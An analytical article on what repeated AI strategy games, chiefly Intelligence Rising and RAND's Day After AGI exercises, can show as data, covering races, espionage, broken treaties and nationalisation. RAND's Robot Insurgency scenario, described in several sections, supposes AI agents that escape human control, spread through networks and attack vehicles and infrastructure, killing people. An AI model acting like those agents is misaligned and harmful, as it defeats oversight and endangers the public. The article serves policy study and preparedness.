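# Treating the outcomes of repeated AI strategy games as data

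## What is an AI strategy game, and what does a session leave behind?

An AI strategy game is a role-play exercise about the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Players act as presidents, ministers or company executives. A facilitator runs the exercise, describes events and usually decides what the players' actions achieve. These games descend from the wargame, which Prussian officers developed in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy. Planners later adapted it to diplomacy, cyber conflict and business competition, and since 2017 several groups have applied it to AI. Some have run the same game dozens of times with different people and report what tends to recur.

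A session is one complete play of a game by one group of people. A series is a set of sessions of the same or nearly the same game that the organisers report together.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University, is a good example. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and reports on 43 sessions played between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions total almost 200 hours, or between four and five hours each. Usually eight to twelve people play in four teams, which represent the US government, the Chinese government and one technology company from each country, typically Alphabet or Microsoft for the US and Tencent or Baidu for China.

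Each team has scores for soft power (roughly, influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. It also has a capacity for AI research, which combines researchers, data and computing hardware. Each turn represents two years. The facilitator first describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate. Every team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. It may take two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think their government or company could do. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. The team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which AI capabilities depend on which earlier ones. Teams can keep any of these moves secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, tells each team privately what its secret ones achieved, and narrates the rest.

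This illustrative turn combines example moves from the article. The Chinese government team secretly orders a cyber operation to get inside Alphabet and copy its research. Tencent sets up university scholarships to attract researchers. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa and puts most of its capacity into basic research. The US team announces that it will nationalise Alphabet.

The facilitator now has to decide the results of four actions. The scholarships and the research centres raise the research capacity of the companies that funded them. The cyber operation depends on the two sides' cyber power and a roll of the dice. Nationalisation in the United States must also pass either a test of domestic stability, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power, which represents the company's lawsuits. The facilitator may also lower the score for global stability,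 which starts at 7 out of 10. Deciding results by rule, dice or judgement is called adjudication, and in Intelligence Rising much of it is judgement on the spot. New AI products also bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which the teams can spend actions on or ignore, and a dice roll decides a US presidential election every second turn.

Play normally continues until a team reaches radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI on the technology tree. *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction to the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reports that sessions frequently span ten to fourteen years of game time, or five to seven turns. Each team that deploys RTAI rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system makes the closing story go badly.

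### Games that end and games that do not

In a race game such as Intelligence Rising, teams playing states and AI companies act on each other over several turns until they reach an ending. The other common design is the fixed-crisis game, in which a single group, usually playing a committee, responds to a crisis the designers wrote in advance.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, has built a platform for games of the second design. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. The game takes two hours and needs no preparation. In the first turn, the committee learns of a huge cyberattack on vehicles,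 drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. The players discuss, recommend a course of action to the president, and look back on their first-turn advice.

The committee's recommendations in the first turn don't change the news in the second. The players never find out whether their plan would have worked, because there is no adjudication and no opposing team. A session produces a discussion and a set of recommendations, which Smith and colleagues sort into key issues, capabilities the players wished they had, and "playbooks", meaning plans that somebody should write beforehand. The topics raised can be counted. For instance, all four groups debated who was responsible for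 the attack, while two chose to discuss how the public would react. But the events were the same in every session, apart from small changes Smith's team made between sessions to sharpen the discussion, so AI agents escaped control in 100 per cent of sessions by design. Only race games let the players' choices decide what happens, so the frequency of outcomes is worth studying only in those games.

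Even then, an ending may not be something one can count. For its first two years, the game that became Intelligence Rising had almost no rules. Players picked their own roles and did whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided the results based on their own picture of the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reproduces part of the closing summary of one such session, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment is 17.1 per cent, though most people are content thanks to a universal basic income. China is preparing to found a small city on Mars. The *New York Times* has confirmed that somebody has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its sources are between 25 and 75 per cent confident that the system is safe.

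It is hard to say what that session has in common with any other. Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events by then, with between 3 and 70 participants, and they concede that the free format made patterns hard to identify. They thought the more structured version, with set roles and a technology tree, gave a better chance of detecting them. When every group plays the same four teams on the same tree, sessions can be compared on questions such as whether anyone deployed RTAI, which team it was, and whether the system was safe. The drawback is that the designers have chosen those questions.

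### What a session leaves behind

A session leaves behind at least the facilitator's memory of it. The findings from the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising are the reflections of three facilitators, who each listed what they had learned and then grouped the lists in a joint discussion. They also had written aids. After a session, the facilitator was encouraged to fill in a form with the date, the place, the kind of group, any changes to the rules, and a narrative of the early, middle, late and closing stages. The facilitator also rated how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, espionage and military threats. The forms cover 17 of the 43 sessions. For about a quarter of the sessions, there was also a report to the client who had booked the game.

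RAND puts a dedicated notetaker in the room. Notes written during play do not depend on anyone's memory months later, but they are selective. The notetakers in the Robot Insurgency sessions listened for key issues, capabilities and playbooks, and recorded needs implied in the conversation as well as those the players stated.

A log of moves would be better for counting. It would list what each team did each turn, in public and in secret, and how the facilitator resolved it, so someone who wasn't there could check a claim against it. The online version of Intelligence Rising ran mainly on Google Slides and Discord, so it must have left some of this record in writing, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe working from the forms, the client reports and their own recollections. A transcript would also record what players said to one another, which is where their reasons for a move appear.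 But transcripts are hard to make because four teams talk at once. In the online sessions, the talk was also spread across parallel video calls and private messages, so the facilitators found the story harder to follow than in person.

Players also report on the sessions themselves. Avin and colleagues close each session with a debrief in which the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden and the players say what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with. If someone writes down these disagreements, they can help separate the players' behaviour from the facilitator's. CSER also surveys participants before and after play, which can show whether the game changed their minds about AI, rather than what happened in the game. Occasionally a player publishes an account. The post *agi development role playing game* describes a session of Intelligence Rising that lists the "AI Alignment Community"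 as a team alongside the two governments and the two companies. Someone who had read only the standard rules would not know that anyone had played it that way.

### What the games are for

The records are patchy mainly because few of these games began as research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call theirs a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion game in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. They designed it primarily for teaching, though they think it is also useful for exploring plausible futures. CSER gives three aims: to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible to people in government, companies and universities, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how those people think about the problem. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* presents its simulations as a way to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption by advanced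 AI. Games have long been used for teaching, and Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, says their benefits for military education are well documented.

A game can serve both teaching and research, but a teacher adapts the exercise to the class, while a researcher who wanted to compare sessions would try to keep everything the same or change one thing on purpose. CSER offers to tailor sessions to the needs of the organisation that books one, and 22 of the 43 sessions were paid workshops.

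Bartels's 2020 review, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, sorts games meant to inform policy into four types. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and how it might develop. Alternative conditions games compare decisions made under different circumstances to find out how much the circumstances matter. Innovation games look for new options that break with current practice. Evaluation games judge what participants do against a standard. All four involve collecting data, but repetition matters more for some than for others. One session of an innovation game that produces a good idea may be worth more than twenty that do not. An alternative conditions game needs several sessions to compare, and its results are naturally reported as frequencies. Neither Intelligence Rising nor the Robot Insurgency exercise was an alternative conditions game, because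 their organisers ran much the same game for different groups. RAND's exercise looks closest to system exploration.

### The main series

RAND has published reports on further crises from the same platform, including *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers a separate set of sessions about criminals who exploit a government-backed AI model. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The group offers on its *About Us* page to run its tabletop exercise for others. The number of sessions behind the scenario comes second-hand, from a teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027*.

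| Series | Organiser | Type of game | Sessions | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early role-play, 2017–2019 | Cambridge and Oxford researchers, with collaborators | Mostly freeform | Over 30 events | Description of the method and first impressions, by Avin and colleagues |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | The same group; now the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay | Race game | 43 | Facilitators' reflections, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
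| Day After AGI | RAND | Fixed-crisis game | "Hundreds" over all scenarios, according to RAND; 4 of Robot Insurgency | A report for each scenario, by Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues and Shenk and colleagues |
| European cyber misuse exercises | RAND | Fixed-crisis game | 3 | Summary of the issues that dominated discussion, by RAND |
| AI Futures Project exercise | AI Futures Project | Race game | Roughly 25 before *AI 2027* | The scenario, which drew on the sessions |

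RAND's hundreds of simulations are the largest number in the table but the least useful for counting endings, because they are spread over different scenarios. Smith and colleagues put off looking for trends until they have enough runs of a single scenario. The figures that matter here are in the dozens.

People who run games seem to disagree about what such numbers are good for. RAND's Rich Girven writes that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", and that each run adds data to "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AI policy. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargame data, holds that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about, and it wants better analysis of patterns across games. Both positions allow counting outcomes, but neither settles what a count means.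 Suppose that 30 of 40 sessions ended with a broken agreement between the United States and China. The rules may make agreements fragile, the sort of person who signs up for an AI strategy game may expect betrayal and act accordingly, or the game may have captured something true about the two governments' positions. The count would be the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is right without other information.

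## What did 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising seem to show?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the three facilitators what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred in the sessions, and how running the game had changed their own views. The paper presents the recurring storylines and behaviours in a table of twelve clusters, which lists each pattern with the rule or game component it involves and an example of a move.

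The table has no column for how often a pattern occurred. The authors count many things about the sessions, such as how many took place in Britain (21) or were for AI companies (four), but not what happened during play. Instead they write "in most games" or "in quite a few games", using "game" to mean session. The closest they come to numbers is "around a third" for Chinese invasions of Taiwan and none for teams that held back RTAI over safety. "Quite a few" could mean 8 of the 43 sessions or 20. The phrases also refer to different sets of sessions, so a reader can't use them to rank the patterns by frequency.

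| Pattern | Authors' wording | Sessions the wording refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other | "almost always" | Those in which all research is public |
| States race through companies they back | "most games" | All |
| States race each other directly | "a large minority" | All |
| Several teams reach RTAI on the final turn | "often" | Not specified |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | "quite a few games" | All |
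| A party defects from an agreement to slow or share RTAI | "common" | "The few games" with such an agreement |
| Governments try to nationalise or partner with companies near the end | "often" | Not specified |
| Teams deceive each other | "most games" | All |
| Government policy reacts to events instead of anticipating them | "usually" | Not specified |
| A Republican president who succeeds a Democrat disrupts US strategy | "usually" | Those with such an election |
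| China invades Taiwan and seizes its chip factories | "around a third" | "The most recent games" |
| A team delays deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns | "no team" | All; the facilitator offered the choice in "almost all" |

### Races between companies and between states

When all the research in a session was public, a race almost always developed between the technology companies. Each company used its actions to recruit researchers or poach them from competitors, and put its research capacity into projects that would increase that capacity further. Governments also sought resources. The US team offered more visas to AI researchers, and the Chinese team invested in making chips. Because research capacity compounds, a company that diverts some of it to safety falls further behind each turn.

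The companies nevertheless talked a lot about safety. They spent time persuading governments, including the rival one, that it mattered, and did some safety research, sometimes jointly. But once a company was close to RTAI, it put most of its capacity into getting there, and either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to share the cost. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical.

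In most sessions the two states also raced each other through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Direct competition between the states was rarer and often required a government to nationalise a company, since the companies had the advantage in research. When neither government was much involved, US companies were more likely to reach RTAI before Chinese ones, but they often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. The facilitators add that races more often led to negotiations in the endgame when players portrayed the leaders of China or the United States more realistically. Nobody measured realism, though, so this may be partly because the facilitators find a negotiating president more believable.

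Several teams often reached RTAI together on the final turn, for instance because a public breakthrough in basic research opened the way to all of them. Since one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending, each extra team added risk. If each system independently had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, to take an invented figure, the chance that all were safe would be 80 per cent with one team deploying and 51 per cent with three. A session could therefore go badly because several fairly careful teams finished together.

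### Blocs, partnerships and nationalisation

The facilitator presents the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but in play they effectively acted as one. Their players spent most turns around the same table and planned their moves together, although nobody had told them to. This is one of the easier patterns to observe, at least in person, because anyone in the room can see who sits together. Its meaning is less clear, since most of the players were European or American and may have been acting out an outsider's picture of China.

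The American side was less closely coordinated. US government players spent the early turns trying to win the companies over, and the companies typically aligned with them or with other Western governments, often in return for benefits such as favourable regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did. Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. In quite a few sessions, the US companies agreed to develop them in exchange for government resources, and many times did so in secret. In other sessions, they refused.

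These relationships tended to become more formal as play went on. Around the middle of a session, teams set up joint bodies, such as an industry collaboration on AI safety. Towards the end, governments often tried to take over the companies or form public-private partnerships with them. China often nationalised its company outright. Complete nationalisation was less common in the United States, where the rules make the government pass extra tests. The usual result there was a partnership in which the company kept the final say over deploying RTAI and the state supplied military protection. The US team very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as a law that lets federal agencies take control of firms critical to national security.

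The facilitators conclude that nationalisation solves the coordination problem best, especially alongside international agreements, and gives the teams their greatest chance of meeting the conditions for winning. They also say that only a few sessions had this combination, and that deception could still undo the agreements and cause a conflict in the endgame.

### Espionage and late attacks

The theft of AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or of research secrets was, in the facilitators' words, "one of the most common things seen in all games", which could mean that it happened in every session or that it was common across the series. Governments did it more than companies, mostly through cyber operations, though some used older methods. In one example, the Chinese team bribed Chinese nationals who worked at Western AI firms. The thefts were often secret, so players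 could learn near the end that a rival had their work. In most sessions, teams also privately used underhanded tactics that they publicly criticised in others. In one case, the Microsoft team signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities before safety research was complete, then secretly advanced them anyway.

Cyber power mattered most in the last turns. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal what it had failed to develop. Theft could succeed even when the defending government and company pooled their cyber power, because the result still depended on a dice roll. A theft on the final turn could change the whole session within minutes. Sometimes it led to negotiations or escalating attacks between the blocs, and sometimes nobody reacted and both blocs deployed RTAI.

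In quite a few sessions, the bloc that was second in the race attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. According to the facilitators, a state that expects its rival to deploy RTAI, and has no treaty to protect its own autonomy afterwards, sees the deployment as a threat to its existence and feels justified in attacking. Attacks were cyber or military, and in a few sessions teams used nuclear weapons. The facilitators reported that military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave each side a reason to deploy before the other did. They also found that military build-ups were less destabilising than cyber build-ups, possibly because teams arm in public but can prepare cyber weapons in secret.

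The paper describes how often these late attacks happened in two different ways. Its table lists an attack in "quite a few games", with the example of a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet. In discussing how their views have changed, the facilitators write that they have "frequently seen" strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict. Without a count, readers can't tell whether "frequently" and "quite a few" refer to the same number of games.

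### Broken agreements

According to the table, teams agreed to slow down or jointly develop RTAI in only a "few games", and defections were common. After such a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and tell it how easy defecting would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team with significant research resources defected.

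The finding is based on a small group of sessions. If "few" means five, then "common" may mean three or four, which is too few to show how often AI treaties break. The facilitators' secret question may also have suggested defection to players who hadn't considered it.

Agreements of some kind must have been more frequent, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues' abstract includes the emergence of international agreements among the main recurring themes. The two statements are compatible if most agreements dealt with something else, such as shared safety research. Teams also negotiated deals in a hurry as RTAI approached. Those talks usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states, and when they did produce a text, somebody often broke it and set off a conflict in the last minutes of the game. The facilitators think a good ending was most likely when teams recognised the scale of the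 problem early, built trust over years of game time, and then agreed a treaty with strict verification.

### Slow governments, elections and Taiwan

The designers set up the game so that, unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create problems for governments to deal with. It is therefore unsurprising that companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to plan in most sessions. The sessions add some detail about how government players behaved. They struggled to invent effective regulation, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued RTAI or large-scale job automation. They rarely prioritized rigorous audits of the companies, which the facilitators consider an obvious response to all the deception. Even the policies that governments adopted in advance often fell short, and in some sessions a government took strong early action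 on safety and then lost interest. Global stability nearly always fell as a result. In the paper's example, it drops from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Elections took up much of the US team's attention. A session has two or three of them, and a US team might spend all its actions before one on trying to win it. When a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, the change was usually very disruptive. The US team abandoned its earlier strategy, other states could no longer rely on its agreements, and such sessions tended to end badly. The paper doesn't describe a similar pattern when a Democrat succeeded a Republican. China, in contrast, came across as consistent and relatively responsible about AI risk.

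Players portrayed new Republican presidents in widely varying ways, and how disruptive each president was depended on the portrayal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues read this variation as a sign of real uncertainty about such a presidency, and as further evidence that political stability in the United States matters for AI risk. The variation may equally reflect differences between the players. The facilitators also report that even US citizens found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

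The study gives a fraction only for Taiwan. In "around a third of the most recent games", access to computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards the island, and the Chinese team invaded and took control of the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The authors don't say which sessions count as recent. Their list includes 15 sessions from the start of 2023, four of them in 2024, so a third could mean five invasions or one. The consequences of an invasion are also somewhat unclear. In the table, Taiwan often comes up but doesn't determine the outcome, and disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it. According to the discussion section, the invasion sets Western companies back "significantly" and in some cases benefits China, if it can restart production. Both could be true if a serious delay to one side rarely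 changed which team finished first, but nobody recorded who won the sessions with and without an invasion.

### Why did no team wait?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team about to deploy RTAI delayed it because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all sessions. They find this notable because the players had often spoken about the importance of AI safety while playing their roles, and many knew about the subject from their own work or studies.

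This claim may be more reliable than the others, even though it also comes from memory and written forms exist for only 17 sessions. People remember whether something ever happened more easily than how often it happened. A team that accepted the offer to wait would have been a striking exception, and the facilitators would probably have remembered it, since they made the offer themselves and worry about AI risk.

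The refusals are harder to interpret. A team that had done all the available safety research may have thought its system was probably safe, and so had no strong reason to wait. The facilitators say that in sessions where China won the race, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. A refusal there is quite different from a refusal by a company that had skipped safety altogether, yet both count towards "no team". The authors don't report how many teams went ahead knowing the risk was high, or what reasons the players gave.

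The choice also came when waiting was least attractive. The deploying team had spent the whole session working toward RTAI, deployment could win it the game, and a rival might be about to deploy as well. Play normally stops at that point, so the players had little time left to benefit from waiting. A real company would also feel pressure from rivals, but it would expect events to continue after its decision. The claim therefore applies more to decisions under those conditions than to whether people who care about safety ever hold back.

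In the same article, the facilitators report that a decision to pause AI development before anyone reached RTAI frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the claim that no team delayed deployment, because that decision comes later, once a team has built RTAI. RTAI becomes possible only at the last of the technology tree's four levels, so a pause before then requires no one to give up a finished system and leaves turns in which safety research can catch up. For example, the United States and China might agree in the third turn to stop below the last level, and everyone might then work on safety for two turns. If one team then built RTAI and turned down the facilitator's offer to wait because it had already done the safety work, the session would count as both a successful pause and another case in which no team delayed deployment.

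The successful pauses are harder to reconcile with the findings on agreements. If most pauses were agreements between the two states, there can only have been a few, because only a few sessions had an agreement to slow RTAI and defections from those were common. "Frequently" would then describe a handful of cases. There may have been more pauses if single teams paused on their own, but the authors don't say who paused or how their rivals responded.

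A better ending after a pause may not be due to the pause. Players who manage to agree on one are probably more cooperative than most, and they might have ended well anyway. Testing whether the pause helped would require comparing similar groups with and without one, which nobody did. The facilitators also call such cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic". They may be right, but this is a judgement about which players behaved believably, and they make no similar remark about the sessions that ended in war.

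In almost every session, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. The facilitators say this could reflect the players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. They thought it often helped steer a session towards safer deployment but didn't guarantee a good ending. This advocacy also helps explain the gap between what teams said and what they did, because a team gives up very little in the game by arguing for safety but could lose by delaying at the end.

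### From the sessions to the recommendations

Gruetzemacher and colleagues finish with advice for policymakers and companies, and the sessions support some of it much better than the rest.

They advise decision-makers to expect rapid change and to plan for a good deal of uncertainty, even a few years ahead. The sessions can't show that AI will progress quickly, because the designers chose the speed. They deliberately set it faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that AI might progress faster than they expected. The designers were dismayed when real progress turned out closer to the game than to their forecasts. To support their advice, they cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would perform on standard tests. This is a decent argument, but it doesn't depend on the game sessions.

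Of the facilitators' recommendations, the advice to coordinate is the most closely tied to what happened in the games. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete, and the facilitators conclude that states and companies should prioritize coordination on safety. They also call for binding agreements with robust technical verification, but the sessions give much less support for this. In the few sessions that had an agreement on RTAI, somebody usually defected, and the facilitators describe no set of sessions in which agreements with strong verification held while those with weak verification failed. Even when every party kept to an agreement to slow down until RTAI was verifiably safe, a dice roll typically still decided the ending.

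On regulation, the authors ask governments to consider whether strict measures might be necessary before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, and whether to extend them to chip makers and the state's own AI research. This is obviously based on the pattern of slow, reactive policy in the games. But the failure of late policy doesn't show that early policy would have worked, and none of the sessions in which governments acted early was a clear success.

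The recommendation on nationalisation goes furthest beyond the evidence. The paper recommends that governments study it now, to avoid having to do it in a hurry with little planning, and that the United States perhaps prepare the legal means, with safeguards, so that a president could use them at very short notice. In the sessions, US teams attempted nationalisation late, if at all, and mostly settled for partnerships. The facilitators do not report a session in which the US government prepared carefully and then took over its companies in an orderly way. Their favourable view of nationalisation comes largely from the Chinese side, where the two teams were already acting as one before any takeover.

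In each of these last three cases, the problem arose in the sessions, but the authors drew the remedy from their knowledge of policy. The sessions don't show that the remedy would have prevented the problem. Testing that, even inside the game, would require similar groups to play sessions with and without the remedy. Many of the recommendations may still be sensible. International relations scholars, for example, have argued for verification in arms control for decades, without evidence from AI games.

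The authors, who ran the sessions, also draw conclusions about the real world from the games, most openly when they describe their own views. Their worry about a military conflict over AI has grown significantly. They write that the risk of an attack by the runner-up is both catastrophic and existential, and they give their observations of play as the reason. They have also become more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states, because they consider this far better than a global catastrophe. Players in quite a few sessions did attack the leader, but this supports a conclusion about real governments only if officials would judge the threat as those players did. The authors' change of mind is evidence of how persuasive they found the sessions.

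## What have RAND and the AI Futures Project reported from repeated games?

RAND's published findings mostly concern what players said they would need in a crisis, because the players in its best-documented games can't change how the crisis develops. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, described what teams did to one another over several turns. RAND has also designed two games about rivalry between states over AI, and the AI Futures Project runs a race game in which the players affect the ending.

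### How an Infinite Potential game runs

RAND calls its platform Infinite Potential and the sessions "Day After AGI" exercises, named after an older RAND method for thinking through a crisis. Most follow the two-hour, two-turn format that Smith and colleagues used for Robot Insurgency. In each turn, an expert briefs the players, they ask questions, and the facilitator leads a discussion of goals and options. Some sessions end with a discussion of what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

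The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and RAND tells players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. Each player represents the interests of a post that RAND assigns, but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. Some groups speak from their own experience instead of playing officials.

Smith and colleagues chose this format because they think the United States is more likely to make AGI policy in response to particular incidents than to manage AGI mainly through policies adopted in advance. They want to know what officials could prepare, so they sort the discussions into issues, capabilities and playbooks. RAND's later reports use the same three headings. The headings are sensible, but almost anything listed under them is something the government lacks. Players in every RAND series wanted the government to have more capacity, but RAND had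 asked them what capacity was missing.

### How many sessions has RAND reported?

In October 2025, Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 27 player hours per session, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours, and fewer than six sessions per scenario. RAND now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

RAND's published reports cover only some of these scenarios. Predd and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, Shenk and colleagues, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* each cover one. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please, describes RAND's report on another, Cyber Surprise. Three other reports cover more than one scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers the Economic Crisis scenario and the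 Business and Civil Society scenario. Another report combines sessions of five scenarios, and the third, on Europe, covers sessions that took place there or used European scenarios.

| Scenario | The crisis | Sessions | Dates of play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then a US company claims to have reached it | 6 | Before mid-October 2025 | Predd and colleagues |
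| Robot Insurgency | Uncontrolled AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | Smith and colleagues |
| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese AI system shuts US spies out of Chinese networks, and cyberattacks follow | 6 | 2025 | Faster, Please |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 | Before April 2026 | Shenk and colleagues |
| Societal Warfare | China exploits American anger about AI, and the campaign escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | RAND |
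| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | AI disrupts the economy and society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | RAND |
| Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control | Several | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | RAND |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | Several | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | RAND |

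The sessions in the table add up to 102, but some are probably counted more than once. Both reports of 26 sessions include Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap by nine months. The report on five scenarios also includes Cyber Surprise, which has its own report, and European Energy, which is presumably covered in the report on Europe too. RAND's summaries don't identify individual sessions, so readers can't remove the duplicates.

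The table covers between 62 and 102 different sessions, depending on how many are duplicates. The four scenarios that have their own reports and don't appear by name in the combined ones (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare) account for 27 sessions. The report on economic and societal impacts adds 26. There were also at least six sessions of Cyber Surprise and at least one each of European Energy, the Korean scenario and Remote Control. These add up to 62, which is the minimum if every other session in the table is a duplicate.

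The duplicates also affect how much weight a repeated finding deserves. If the same concern about jobs appears in two reports, 52 groups may seem to share it, even though some of the remarks came from the same people on the same afternoon.

These totals exclude the three European cyber misuse exercises, which RAND ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each one fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

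### Players wanted to know what was going on

In most of these scenarios, the players' main difficulty was that they couldn't tell what was happening. In Robot Insurgency, players made incompatible plans depending on who they thought had carried out the cyberattack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for preempting Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

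Players in other games faced similar problems. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether China could really reach AGI in twelve months, and whether the American company really had. The Cyber Surprise players lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system, LING MAO, and about how far comparable American models had progressed. The European officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. In all these cases, the players wanted governments to be able to evaluate AI systems themselves.

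Every group discussed who was behind the attack. This is the most consistent finding across RAND's scenarios, but the designers made it likely. Smith and colleagues left out the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited players to consider who was responsible. The evidence in Cyber Surprise points to Beijing without settling the matter. How the players dealt with the question is more informative, especially their recognition that the possible responses were mutually exclusive.

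Planners may also learn more from topics that only some groups raised than from topics that all of them raised. All four Robot Insurgency groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments in the second turn. Participants in only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the committee might have no safe way to contact anyone. They asked for a secure means of communication.

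By "in all exercises", Smith and colleagues also sometimes mean only that at least some participants in each group made a point, such as the argument that AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences. A concern that occurs to only a fifth of players could therefore easily look universal. If each of twelve players independently has a 20 per cent chance of raising a topic, there is a 93 per cent chance that somebody raises it in a given session and about a 75 per cent chance that it comes up in all four.

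### Escalation and the rivalry with China

According to Faster, Please, participants in Cyber Surprise were strikingly willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using whatever access to Chinese networks the United States still had. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

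This resembles the late attacks in Intelligence Rising, where the team in second place often struck the leader before it could deploy RTAI. The similarity is some evidence that people who play national leaders turn to sabotage when a rival seems about to gain a permanent advantage, even in games with quite different rules. The comparison is limited, however, because a team that attacks in Intelligence Rising may face retaliation, and the facilitator narrates the damage. The Cyber Surprise players made recommendations to a president who never carried them out, so an aggressive proposal had no consequences for them. RAND's scenario also encourages their reasoning, since it opens with the United States losing access to Chinese networks.

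The groups in Robot Insurgency were more cooperative than those in Cyber Surprise and, in some ways, more aggressive. All four wanted to set up a private channel to Beijing before any crisis, for dealing with rogue AI agents. All four also wanted to counterattack the agents but weren't sure how. Their options ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over a wide area. Since the enemy in this scenario isn't a state, the difference is probably due more to the crises than to the players.

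Perhaps the most useful finding on escalation comes from Two Moonshots, in which Predd and colleagues describe how players' recommendations varied with their beliefs. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could help American companies but destabilise relations with China. They favoured aggressive action even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up their own. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

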